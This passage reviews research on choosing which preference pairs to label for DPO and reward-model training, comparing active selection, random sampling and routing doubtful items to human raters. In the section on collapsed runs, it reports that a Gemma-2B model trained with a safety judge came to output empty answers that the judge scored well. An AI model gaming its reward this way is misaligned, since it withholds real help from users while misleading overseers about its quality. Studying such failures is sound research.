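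Pairs that a rater finds nearly equal also produce conflicting labels. At the start of DPO training, each label pushes the model towards the preferred answer with the same basic strength. If a rater has a 50% chance of preferring the more cautious answer in each of 100 similar pairs, about 50 labels push the model towards caution and 50 push it away, so they cancel out. If the chance is 90%, the labels split about 90 to 10, leaving a net push of 80 labels towards caution. Near-ties can help estimate a rater's preferences precisely, but they do little to move a language model in a useful direction.

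The weaker contrast between answers in the larger datasets probably also explains why models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs from random selection, InfoMax or DTS. Training a good reward model took many more labels. Even with selection, it took about 40,000 pairs to match the full original UltraFeedback dataset, from which the prompts came.

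The gap itself seems to matter more than the estimates of uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no labels. It pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's answer as better. Its fine-tuning gain was +0.137, higher than that of any active method, but its reward-model gain was only +0.100, far below random selection. This may be because a reward model trained only on answers from the same two models learns to tell those models apart rather than to assess quality.

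The pool of answers also has to contain some bad ones. When DRTS chose only among answers from the 15 largest models, its fine-tuning gain fell to +0.017. With answers from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090.

The advantage of selection also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS gained 0.158 with IPO and 0.181 with SimPO, compared with 0.123 and 0.166 for random selection. DRTS's lead with SimPO is about as large as the ordinary variation between training runs, although DRTS reached its best results with fewer pairs.

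These results are awkward for a team paying experts. A cheap judge can usually tell a good answer from a terrible one, so a doctor is rarely needed for such pairs. A doctor is more useful when two answers look equally good but one contains a subtle error, and a rule that favours large predicted gaps will seldom select that pair.

### Updating the model as labels arrive

A Google DeepMind team reports a large saving from a method that does ask about the most uncertain pairs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with four algorithms:

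| Algorithm | Which model writes the answers | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A newly trained model every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated every 64 labels | The two of 16 whose outcome is most uncertain |

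The last algorithm uses 100 heads. Each head predicts the probability that one answer will beat the other, and the algorithm picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

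The researchers measured how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what the offline algorithm achieved with 200,000.

That tenfold saving combines two changes. The offline algorithm keeps collecting comparisons between the starting model's answers, including mistakes that the trained model no longer makes, while the online algorithm collects comparisons between the current model's answers. That difference explains the improvement from offline to online, and it involves no active selection because the online algorithm still chooses pairs at random. Only the further improvement from online to information-directed exploration measures the value of choosing uncertain pairs. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous and plot all four curves, but give no separate figure for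 either.

Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for an answer is the reward model's estimate of its chance of winning, minus one half, so an answer with an 80% chance gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge", and training no longer collapsed. The nudge also contributed to the saving, so the saving did not come only from choosing which pairs people label.

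There are two likely reasons why uncertain pairs helped here when InfoMax did so badly with DPO. The first is that all 16 answers come from the model in training, so the algorithm can't fill its dataset with erratic answers from weaker models. The second is that the labels train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. For that second step, Asghari and colleagues include the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. They therefore use uncertain pairs to learn what the rater wants and clear contrasts to teach it to the language model, whereas DPO has to use the same pairs for both. They could not get competitive results when they updated the language model without a reward model, and a separate study of online DPO found little benefit from active selection.

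### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve crosses 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. They then extended the curves. Their experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve runs to 5,000 times as many labels as they had data for.

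A small error in b greatly changes the estimated saving over that distance. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be only about 230-fold.

Even the measured tenfold saving comes from simulated raters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied every label and judged the final answers. It chose between answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning algorithms also assume. Real raters get tired, disagree and sometimes prefer whichever answer they read first, so the saving could be smaller with people. Asghari and colleagues also say they don't provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

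### Choosing prompts by how much their answers differ

Both systems take the prompts as given and choose only which answers to compare. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose the prompts instead in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they sample several answers, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would be preferred to each of the others, and calculate the variance of those probabilities.

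A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers. If the probability that one answer is preferred to another is between 45% and 55% for every pair, the variance of these probabilities is at most 0.0025. A question about how to hack a computer might produce refusals half the time and instructions the other half. If a refusal has a 95% chance of being preferred to instructions and answers of the same kind are evenly matched, the variance is about 0.10.

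Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Other things being equal, the limit is about 3.4 times as high for the hacking question as for the question about being an AI. This is a good reason to skip prompts with very low variance, but a high-variance prompt may still produce an update that is small or not useful.

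In experiments by Guo and colleagues, models trained on prompts with high variance were better than models trained on random prompts. On UltraFeedback, training on the top 10% of prompts gave better results than training on the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human annotations, but according to Melikidze and colleagues, UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset labelled by an automated judge.

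## The view that random selection is hard to beat

Drawing examples at random is the simplest selection rule, and many other rules don't beat it. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, selecting data with InfoMax produced a worse language model than selecting it at random. Supporters of random sampling think such results are common enough to make it the sensible default.

### What a random sample offers

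A random sample has roughly the same mix of examples as the pool, so a model trained on it learns from about the mix it will be given in use. With 500 labels, a kind of example that makes up 1% of the pool has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once. Rarer kinds are more likely to be missed, which is why Lewis and Gale turned to uncertainty sampling.

Drawing a random sample takes almost no effort and doesn't require a working model. Active learning usually scores items with the model being trained, which is least reliable at the start, when the team chooses the first items to label. A team that samples at random can also send all 500 items to its experts on the first day, without waiting for the model to retrain between batches.

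Random selection also avoids building the dataset around one model's weaknesses. Teams replace their models often but may keep expert labels for years, so they need labels that will also help the next model.

### A direct test

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the answers and a judge labels pairs of them during training. The researchers used four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on good answers, then used the result as both the starting point for DPO and the frozen reference it needs. Three sets of 10,000 examples covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions (the last from UltraFeedback).

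Their active rule has two steps:

1. It samples several answers to each prompt and averages −log P(answer), an estimate of entropy. It keeps the prompts with the highest values, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers.
2. From those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

Under DPO, the language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer:

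implicit reward = β × log(P under the current model / P under the frozen reference)

Here β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as probable has an implicit reward of 0.30, and one that it has made half as probable has a reward of −0.07, a gap of 0.37. The rule therefore selects prompts with uncertain answers, but then selects the pairs on which the model's implied preference is strongest.

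The judges were three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa was deliberately weak, Skywork was a strong general model, and Beaver specialised in safety. Oh and colleagues measured how often each trained model beat its starting version according to the judge, and how its average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each setting three times.

Their results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10:

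| Judge | Settings | Random ahead | Mean win rate, random | Mean win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 67% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 85% | 80% |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 68% | 60% |

The GPT-5 results are probably the best guide to what would happen with careful expert labels, and they are the least favourable to active selection. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the model trained on actively selected data won 49% of comparisons with its starting version, so the judge detected no improvement from training. The model trained on randomly selected data won 55%.

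Active selection also took about 20.2 times as long as random selection, at 180.93 seconds versus 8.95 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model. Three minutes of computing costs little compared with a batch of expert labels, so the lack of improvement would matter more than the delay to a team paying doctors.

### The runs that collapsed

Active selection did have one apparent advantage. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection but barely changed (+0.06) with active selection.

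Results with random selection varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.90 points, compared with 0.36 for active selection. A single collapsed run could account for both the mean and the standard deviation. For example, if one run lost 27.9 points and the other two lost 0.4 each, both figures would be almost exactly as reported.

Oh and colleagues also tracked Gemma-2B's answers as it trained with this judge. The answers averaged 206 characters at the start and 97 after 100 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. Presumably the safety judge scored empty answers well because they can't contain anything harmful.

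They suggest that active selection may stabilize models prone to collapse, even though it doesn't meaningfully raise win rates. Their other results support this only weakly. On harmlessness, random selection had average losses of more than nine points in three settings, while active selection had none that large. On UltraFeedback, each method had losses that large in three settings. In one of those, Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge, active selection lost 9.42 points while random selection gained 1.11.

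No model collapsed when GPT-5 was the judge. A better judge may therefore prevent collapse more reliably than a selection rule does, although the GPT-5 runs also used a lower learning rate, which makes training updates smaller.

### Data chosen for a different model

Researchers worried about reusing selected data long before online DPO. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's warning, from a 2009 survey, that a training set built with active learning is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it".

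Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this view by having one model choose the training data for another. They used three kinds of text classifier, all simpler than today's language models, and three selection rules: uncertainty sampling, query by committee and a version of BALD. Selection beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the same model chose the data and learned from it, but in 37.5% when a different model learned from it.

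Some of the losses were large. In one test, a type of neural network called a CNN learned to classify customer reviews from 20% of the pool:

| Who chose the reviews | CNN's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 74.1% |
| A committee of CNNs | 74.9% |
| A committee of LSTMs, another type of network | 65.2% |

Selection worked better on a second task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. It gave consistent gains on this task, even when the selected data was used to train a different model.

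Lowell and colleagues found that at least one rule beat random sampling in 75% of the classification settings, but the successful rule differed between settings. A team has to choose its rule in advance, and it could check that choice only by also labelling a large random sample, which would cancel the saving.

Later evidence is kinder to selection. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the transfer test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three pretrained language models. They compared 72 transfers with random sampling, first over the whole learning curve up to 1,500 labels and then over the part after the first 500:

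| Result of transfer | Whole curve | After 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Better than random | 40 | 56 |
| No significant difference | 15 | 11 |
| Worse than random | 17 | 5 |

Entropy gave 11 of the 17 bad transfers, while BADGE, which looks for items that are both uncertain and unlike one another, gave only two. Jelenić and colleagues think this is because the line between categories falls in roughly the same place across pretrained models. BADGE picks items from all along that line at every step, while entropy starts with clusters of similar items that differ from model to model.

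The old transfer problem therefore looks much less serious for pretrained models, at least for teams with thousands of labels. A team with only 500 expert labels would still use all of them in the part of the curve where most of the losses occurred.

Random selection also loses some of its advantage in reusability when the data consist of preference pairs. In online DPO, the current model writes every answer, so even a random pair contains only that model's answers, and a later model may write quite different ones. The argument for reusability is stronger when the data come from a fixed pool, such as a collection of real user questions.

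### When the score is a poor guide

Selection can also fail because the score doesn't identify the useful examples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained a 417-million-parameter reward model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Their study used human choices, unlike the preference studies with automated judges.

In one experiment, an active learning algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for the one that scored highest. It scored them by uncertainty sampling or by one of two rules that used a committee of reward models. After 4,096 labels, none of the three methods was significantly better than random selection.

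To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model whose preference probabilities they knew. They could then check whether the committee disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

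A formula that animal breeders use to predict the gain from selective breeding shows how much a weak correlation matters. If a team picks the highest-scoring of 16 random examples, then

extra value of the chosen label = r × 1.77 × s

where r is the correlation between the score and the label's true value, and s is how much the labels vary in value (their standard deviation as a share of the average). The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

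| Correlation (r) | Variation in value (s) | Extra value over a random label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.36 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.36 | 60% | 38% |
| 0 | any | 0% |

If the selection score has a correlation of 0.36 with the value of a label and the pool varies little, selection adds so little that an ordinary experiment could miss the benefit. If the score favours confusing or badly written examples, the correlation can be negative, and selection does worse than random choice. These numbers are only a rough guide to the result of Gleave and Irving, who measured correlation with the model's error rather than with the value of a label.

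Their test also left little room for improvement. Even when they trained the same model on all 93,000 comparisons, it predicted people's choices only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Halitaj and Zubiaga (2025), in *ALPET*, report mixed results on a different task, spotting Wikipedia sentences that need a citation in Catalan, Basque and Albanian. Their method reduced the number of labels needed by about two thirds or more compared with an older one, but they gave both methods actively selected examples, so the reduction comes from how they trained the classifier, not from selection.

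In one comparison of selection rules with random sampling, most gains were small and depended on the language and the number of labels. Only three combinations of selection rule and dataset size beat random sampling in all three languages. Two of them used a rule that groups similar sentences and takes one from each group.

The design probably hid some of the benefit of selection. Halitaj and Zubiaga used each rule to select 3,000 sentences per class, then drew training sets of 50 to 500 per class at random from those. A small training set was therefore not made up of the sentences the rule would have selected first.

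### How far the negative results reach

Supporters of active learning can reply that Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, as they acknowledge, and that the rule has obvious flaws. Its entropy score is high when a prompt allows many different answers. A request for a poem would score well even if all the poems were equally good and comparing them would teach the model little. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers.

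The second step can't distinguish one pair from another at the start of training, because the current model and the frozen reference are identical and every implicit reward is zero. Later, the gap shows what training has already changed, which is not necessarily what the model still needs to learn. As with a reward model, a label changes the model a lot if it contradicts a large lead, but only a little if it confirms one. The rule is therefore useful mainly when it happens to select a pair that the model confidently misranks, and it can't target those pairs.

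Three runs per setting is also a very small sample. In the Gemma-2B test with Beaver, win rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points with each method, so the two averages would have to differ by about 45 points for the difference to be statistically significant. This objection is weaker for the results from the GPT-5 judges, because those runs varied far less and random selection was ahead every time.

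Two other common objections to the negative results, that the models were small and the annotators automated, do not explain why the existing studies disagree. The studies that favour selection also used automated judges, with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The one negative result from human labels, by Gleave and Irving, agrees with the negative results from automated judges. Larger models or expert labels might still change the outcome.

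### Why the studies disagree

The studies of preference data differ in where the answers came from, what the rule looked for and what the labels trained:

| Study | Source of answers | Target of the rule | What the labels trained | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Current model | Uncertain prompts, then implicit reward gap | Language model, by DPO | No consistent gain |
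| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | 30 models | Uncertainty | Language model, by DPO | Worse |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS and DeltaUCB | 30 models | Quality gap | Language model, by DPO | Much better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Current model | Uncertainty | Reward model, then language model | Better |
| Gleave and Irving | Existing summaries | Uncertainty | Reward model only | No gain |

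Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong pretraining. They argue that a modern model has already learned most of what it needs, so alignment mainly adjusts its style and almost any pair of its answers is good enough to train on. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model that gained so much from DRTS had also been extensively pretrained.

The strongest evidence is about what the selection rule targets, because Melikidze and colleagues changed only how they picked the pair of answers and kept the prompts, the pool of answers, the judge and the training method the same. They also tried MaxMin, a rule that has the judge score all 30 answers and keeps the best and the worst. Its fine-tuning gain was +0.111, close to the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB, although it uses no estimate of uncertainty. For DPO, a clear difference in quality between the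 two answers therefore seems to matter more than uncertainty.

The variety of the pool probably matters too. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes almost certainly include large gaps in quality for a rule to find, while several answers from one model may differ in little but their wording. In the breeding formula, a uniform pool has a low s, so selecting by even a good score gains little. This would explain why the second step of the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which also looked for a gap, achieved so little.

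But selection can still help when the pool comes from a single model. Asghari and colleagues reported a benefit with 16 answers from the current model. They used their labels to train a reward model, which may make better use of close comparisons than DPO does. Training a reward model isn't enough on its own, though, since Gleave and Irving also trained one on uncertain pairs and found no benefit. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the task, the number of labels and how they estimated uncertainty, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

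Prompt coverage is another possible cause. DRTS and DeltaUCB choose one pair for every prompt, so they cover the same prompts as random selection. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that discards whole prompts before selecting pairs. They didn't test the two steps separately, so the choice of prompts could have cancelled a benefit from the choice of pairs.

### An experiment that could settle it

A controlled experiment would vary these factors one at a time. It would compare a pool of 16 answers from the current model with a pool of 16 answers from models of very different quality. From each pool, the researchers would pick one pair per prompt once at random, once by uncertainty and once by predicted quality gap. They would then train one language model directly on the labels with DPO and another through a reward model. The starting model, the prompts, the judge and the number of labels would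 stay the same.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| DPO needs a clear quality gap | With DPO, the gap rule beats random selection in both pools |
| Selection needs a varied pool | Both rules beat random selection only in the varied pool, if at all |
| Uncertain pairs need a reward model | The uncertainty rule beats random selection only when the labels train a reward model |

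More than one of these could be true. Running each of the design's 12 conditions five times would take 60 training runs. If win rates varied by about 3 points between runs, as they did in many of the stable settings in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, five runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 points.

Two additions would make the results more useful to a team that pays experts. The researchers could train a second, unrelated model on each finished dataset to see whether the selected pairs are still useful. They could also have experts relabel a few hundred pairs from each condition. If the automated judge made more mistakes on the uncertain pairs than on the random ones, uncertainty selection might work better with expert labels than it does in experiments with an automated judge.

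## The view that models should label most items and people the doubtful ones

A team that has experts label 500 items from a pool of 10,000 leaves 9,500 unlabelled, however it chooses the 500. Supporters of routing want a model to label the rest so that the team can train on them too.

### How routing works

Routing usually takes four steps:

1. A model labels every item in the pool.
2. A score ranks the labels by how likely they are to be wrong.
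3. Experts relabel items from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.
4. The team trains the next model on the expert labels and the remaining model labels together.

Some teams then go back to step 2 with the new model, whose doubts will differ from the old one's.

In the invented pool, a team with twice the budget could have experts relabel all 1,000 doubtful items, which would leave only the 180 errors among the confident labels, or 1.8% of the pool. No further search of the doubtful group can find those, so progress then becomes very slow:

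| Expert labels | Errors left | Error rate | Labels per error corrected in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 4.8% | – |
| 500 | 330 | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,500 | 170 | 1.7% | 50 |

At $7.50 a judgement, correcting an error costs $25 in the doubtful group and $375 in the confident one. It makes sense to stop checking labels when correcting an error would cost more than leaving it in. Spending $375 to correct a label might be worthwhile for a drug dose, but not for a joke.

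### Finding wrong labels with a reward model

The score in step 2 doesn't have to come from the model that produced the labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study of what they call "targeted human feedback", use a separate reward model. They have GPT-4o label every preference pair and train the reward model on those labels. Then they calculate, for each pair,

reward difference = r(answer labelled better) − r(answer labelled worse)

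and rank the pairs from the highest difference to the lowest. A large positive difference means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label. A negative one means that it prefers the other answer, even though it trained on that very label. This happens because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o usually prefers the more accurate answer but sometimes marks a less accurate one as better, the reward model learns the usual pattern and contradicts the exceptions.

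The ranked differences form a falling curve, and Xu and colleagues look for two places where its slope changes sharply. Labels to the left of the first, the "elbow", are mostly right. Labels to the right of the second, the "knee", are much less reliable. They also mark a "reflection point", where the difference is as far below zero as the elbow is above it. Suppose the elbow is at +3 and the knee at +0.5:

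| Reward difference | Position on the curve | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Left of the elbow | Keep the model label |
| 0.5 to 3 | Between elbow and knee | Keep some of the labels for training |
| −3 to 0.5 | Between knee and reflection point | People label, starting from −3 |
| Below −3 | Beyond the reflection point | Reverse the label automatically |

Xu and colleagues assume the labels in the last row are wrong, without having anyone check them, because the reward model's scores contradict those labels as strongly as they support the ones above the elbow. They save human labelling for less obvious cases.

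They then train a new reward model on the human labels, the model labels to the left of the elbow, and some model labels from the middle of the curve, and repeat the process. They repeat each human label four times so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh the human ones. Early rounds leave out much of the middle, where many labels are wrong, and later rounds include more of it as the labels improve.

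This process uses a random quarter of the dataset. In each round, people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then relabels everything.

### Matching full human labelling with 6% of the labels

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

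They also used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the same model before DPO. The win rates were:

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
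| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The test used 4,000 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The lead over full human labelling is small given that margin, but the targeted labels did at least as well. GPT-4o mini's labels began 2.6 and 5.6 points less accurate than GPT-4o's on the two datasets, and human labels on 10% of the pairs almost closed both gaps.

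These percentages still mean a lot of labelling. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 labels, and 7% of TL;DR is about 6,500. Both are far more than a team can label if it can afford only 500 expert labels.

### Whose labels they were

Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels in the datasets and reversed every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the edited labels as the truth in all their experiments, and revealed one whenever the method required a human label.

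The labels were edited because both datasets contain many mistakes. A language model trained on the edited labels also did better than one trained on the originals, winning 55.7% rather than 51.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. But the editing probably made the task easier, because it reversed the human choices that a reward model finds hardest to predict, and the method under test depends on a reward model. The editing also required a human label on every pair, so a team starting without labels couldn't get similar ones for 6% of the work. Real people would presumably make more mistakes on the hard pairs that the method sends them.

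The comparison with random selection has a different weakness. The random baseline simply mixed its human labels with GPT-4o's, while the targeted version also repeated its human labels and left suspect model labels out of training. In a separate test that began with GPT-4o mini's labels, these extra steps made almost all the difference. The reward model's accuracy after five rounds was:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
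|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Targeted human labels, with both | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted labels on their own added less than one point. Random labels might also have done much better with repetition and filtering, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. The results therefore support the whole procedure but give little evidence of how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs.

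Xu and colleagues found that collecting the human labels over several rounds rather than all at once raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points. They saw no clear benefit from very small batches, and they recommend about two rounds.

### Routing by confidence in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected new human judgments of whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. They had 1,918 sentences with reference labels from high-quality raters.

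Their AI rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and judges the sentence. It repeats this 50 times. Its label is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of valid attempts that agree with that verdict. The human raters were 475 crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

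When the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, they replaced its label with the human one. This applied to 280 sentences:

| Rater | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority verdict | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The combination beat the AI alone even though the people were less accurate overall. The gain is easy to calculate:

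gain = share of items routed × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The formula shows that routing an item to people is justified only if they judge it better than the model does, even when the model is uncertain.

The AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the doubtful group, and replacing its labels there with the crowdworkers' reduced the total by 30. The other 125 errors were in sentences that no person reviewed under this rule. Sending more sentences to the crowdworkers wouldn't have fixed this, because they were less accurate than the AI where it was confident. It might have been worth consulting a professional fact-checker on more of the sentences.

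Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high. They acknowledge that they didn't set the cut-off on separate data.

### What to show the rater

One way to speed up the human work is to show raters the model's conclusion and ask them to confirm or correct it. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of raters, one working unaided and the others seeing different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters working unaided were right 69.3% of the time. Those given a list of search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help significantly improved accuracy.

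Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were about 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and showing raters the AI's confidence as well didn't remove it. Raters who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

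People in another group saw two opposing arguments from the AI, one for each verdict. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not improve either. Jain and colleagues suggest that there may have been too much text to read.

When the researchers collected more ratings from people who were shown the evidence and took the majority verdict, accuracy reached 84.5% on the doubtful sentences and 91.3% on the whole set. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since many of the raters had done the task before. In a later round with even more experienced raters, showing the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were working alone.

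It is therefore safest for a team using experts to hide the model's label from them. If seeing it led experts to accept one in five of the model's wrong labels, relabelling all 1,000 doubtful items in the invented pool would leave 240 errors instead of 180, for the same money. Doctors may be less easily swayed than crowdworkers, but any deference to the model does the most harm on doubtful items, because the model is often wrong about them.

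### The value of labels that nobody checks

Routing also differs from active learning in using the model labels that people never see. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, offer a formula for what those labels are worth. Take N correct labels and add M model labels, a share ε of which are wrong. In their formula, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one becomes smaller by a factor of at least

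√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

Each model label counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one, where ε is the chance that it is wrong. A label with a 50% chance of being wrong counts as zero. In the invented pool, a doubtful label with a 30% chance of error counts as 0.16 of a correct label, and a confident one with a 2% chance counts as 0.92. Having an expert relabel a doubtful item adds 0.84 of a correct label, about ten times as much as relabelling a confident one. The formula assumes that errors are random. If the model is always wrong about the same drug, its errors don't cancel out, and a model trained on those labels learns the same mistake.

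The CoAct method works on problems with a definite answer, such as school mathematics. The model being trained answers each problem eight times and treats the most common answer as the better one and the least common as the worse one. The problem's consistency score is the share of the eight attempts that gave the most common answer. Problems with low consistency go to a stronger labeller. Because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, the labeller also gets some high-consistency problems that look unlike those on which it has already confirmed the model's answer. The rest keep the model's own labels.

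The stronger labeller checked 300 problems in each of four rounds. It was GPT-5 with the correct answers in front of it, so the experiment tells us nothing about how people would label the same problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose as follows:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5% |
| Checked labels on random problems | 34.6% |
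| Checked labels on problems chosen by CoAct | 36.4% |
| The same, plus the model's own labels | 41.2% |
| The same, plus new problems written by the model | 43.6% |

Choosing which problems to check improved on random choice by only 1.8 points. Uncertainty sampling by entropy did about equally well (36.6%), and the best competing selection rule did better (39.4%). CoAct overtook them all by training on labels that nobody had checked. This supports routing items between models and people, but not any particular way of choosing the doubtful ones.

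Those labels have to be reasonably good from the start. On a harder set of competition problems, where the Llama model began at 4.6%, CoAct was behind every other method, including random selection, after the first round. Xu, Parmar and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the model's early labels. They also note that they tested only tasks with objective answers. Counting matching answers doesn't work for a question such as which of two replies to a worried patient is kinder.

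### Setting the threshold with human labels

Every routing method needs a threshold above which an item is too doubtful for the model to label. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee that an LLM judge will agree with people on at least, say, 90% of the comparisons it decides. The judge can leave the rest undecided.

They start with about 500 pairs that people have labelled. At a very strict threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that pass, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is below 10%, they relax the threshold a little and test again, and they stop before the limit goes above 10%. With invented numbers and a 90% confidence limit:

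| Confidence required | Pairs that pass | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The threshold stays at 0.9, although the observed rate at 0.8 was also under 10%. With this extra caution, Jung and colleagues met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs on the TL;DR summaries, each using a different random sample. When they used the observed rate instead, with GPT-4 as the judge, they met it in only 47.5%.

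The judge's confidence also needs to match how often people agree with it, and they found that LLM judges greatly overestimate this agreement. They therefore prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's choices, and average the probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its real agreement with people from 22 percentage points to under 10. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces these simulated annotators with a confidence score learned from data, and reports meeting an 85% target more often on all four datasets tested.

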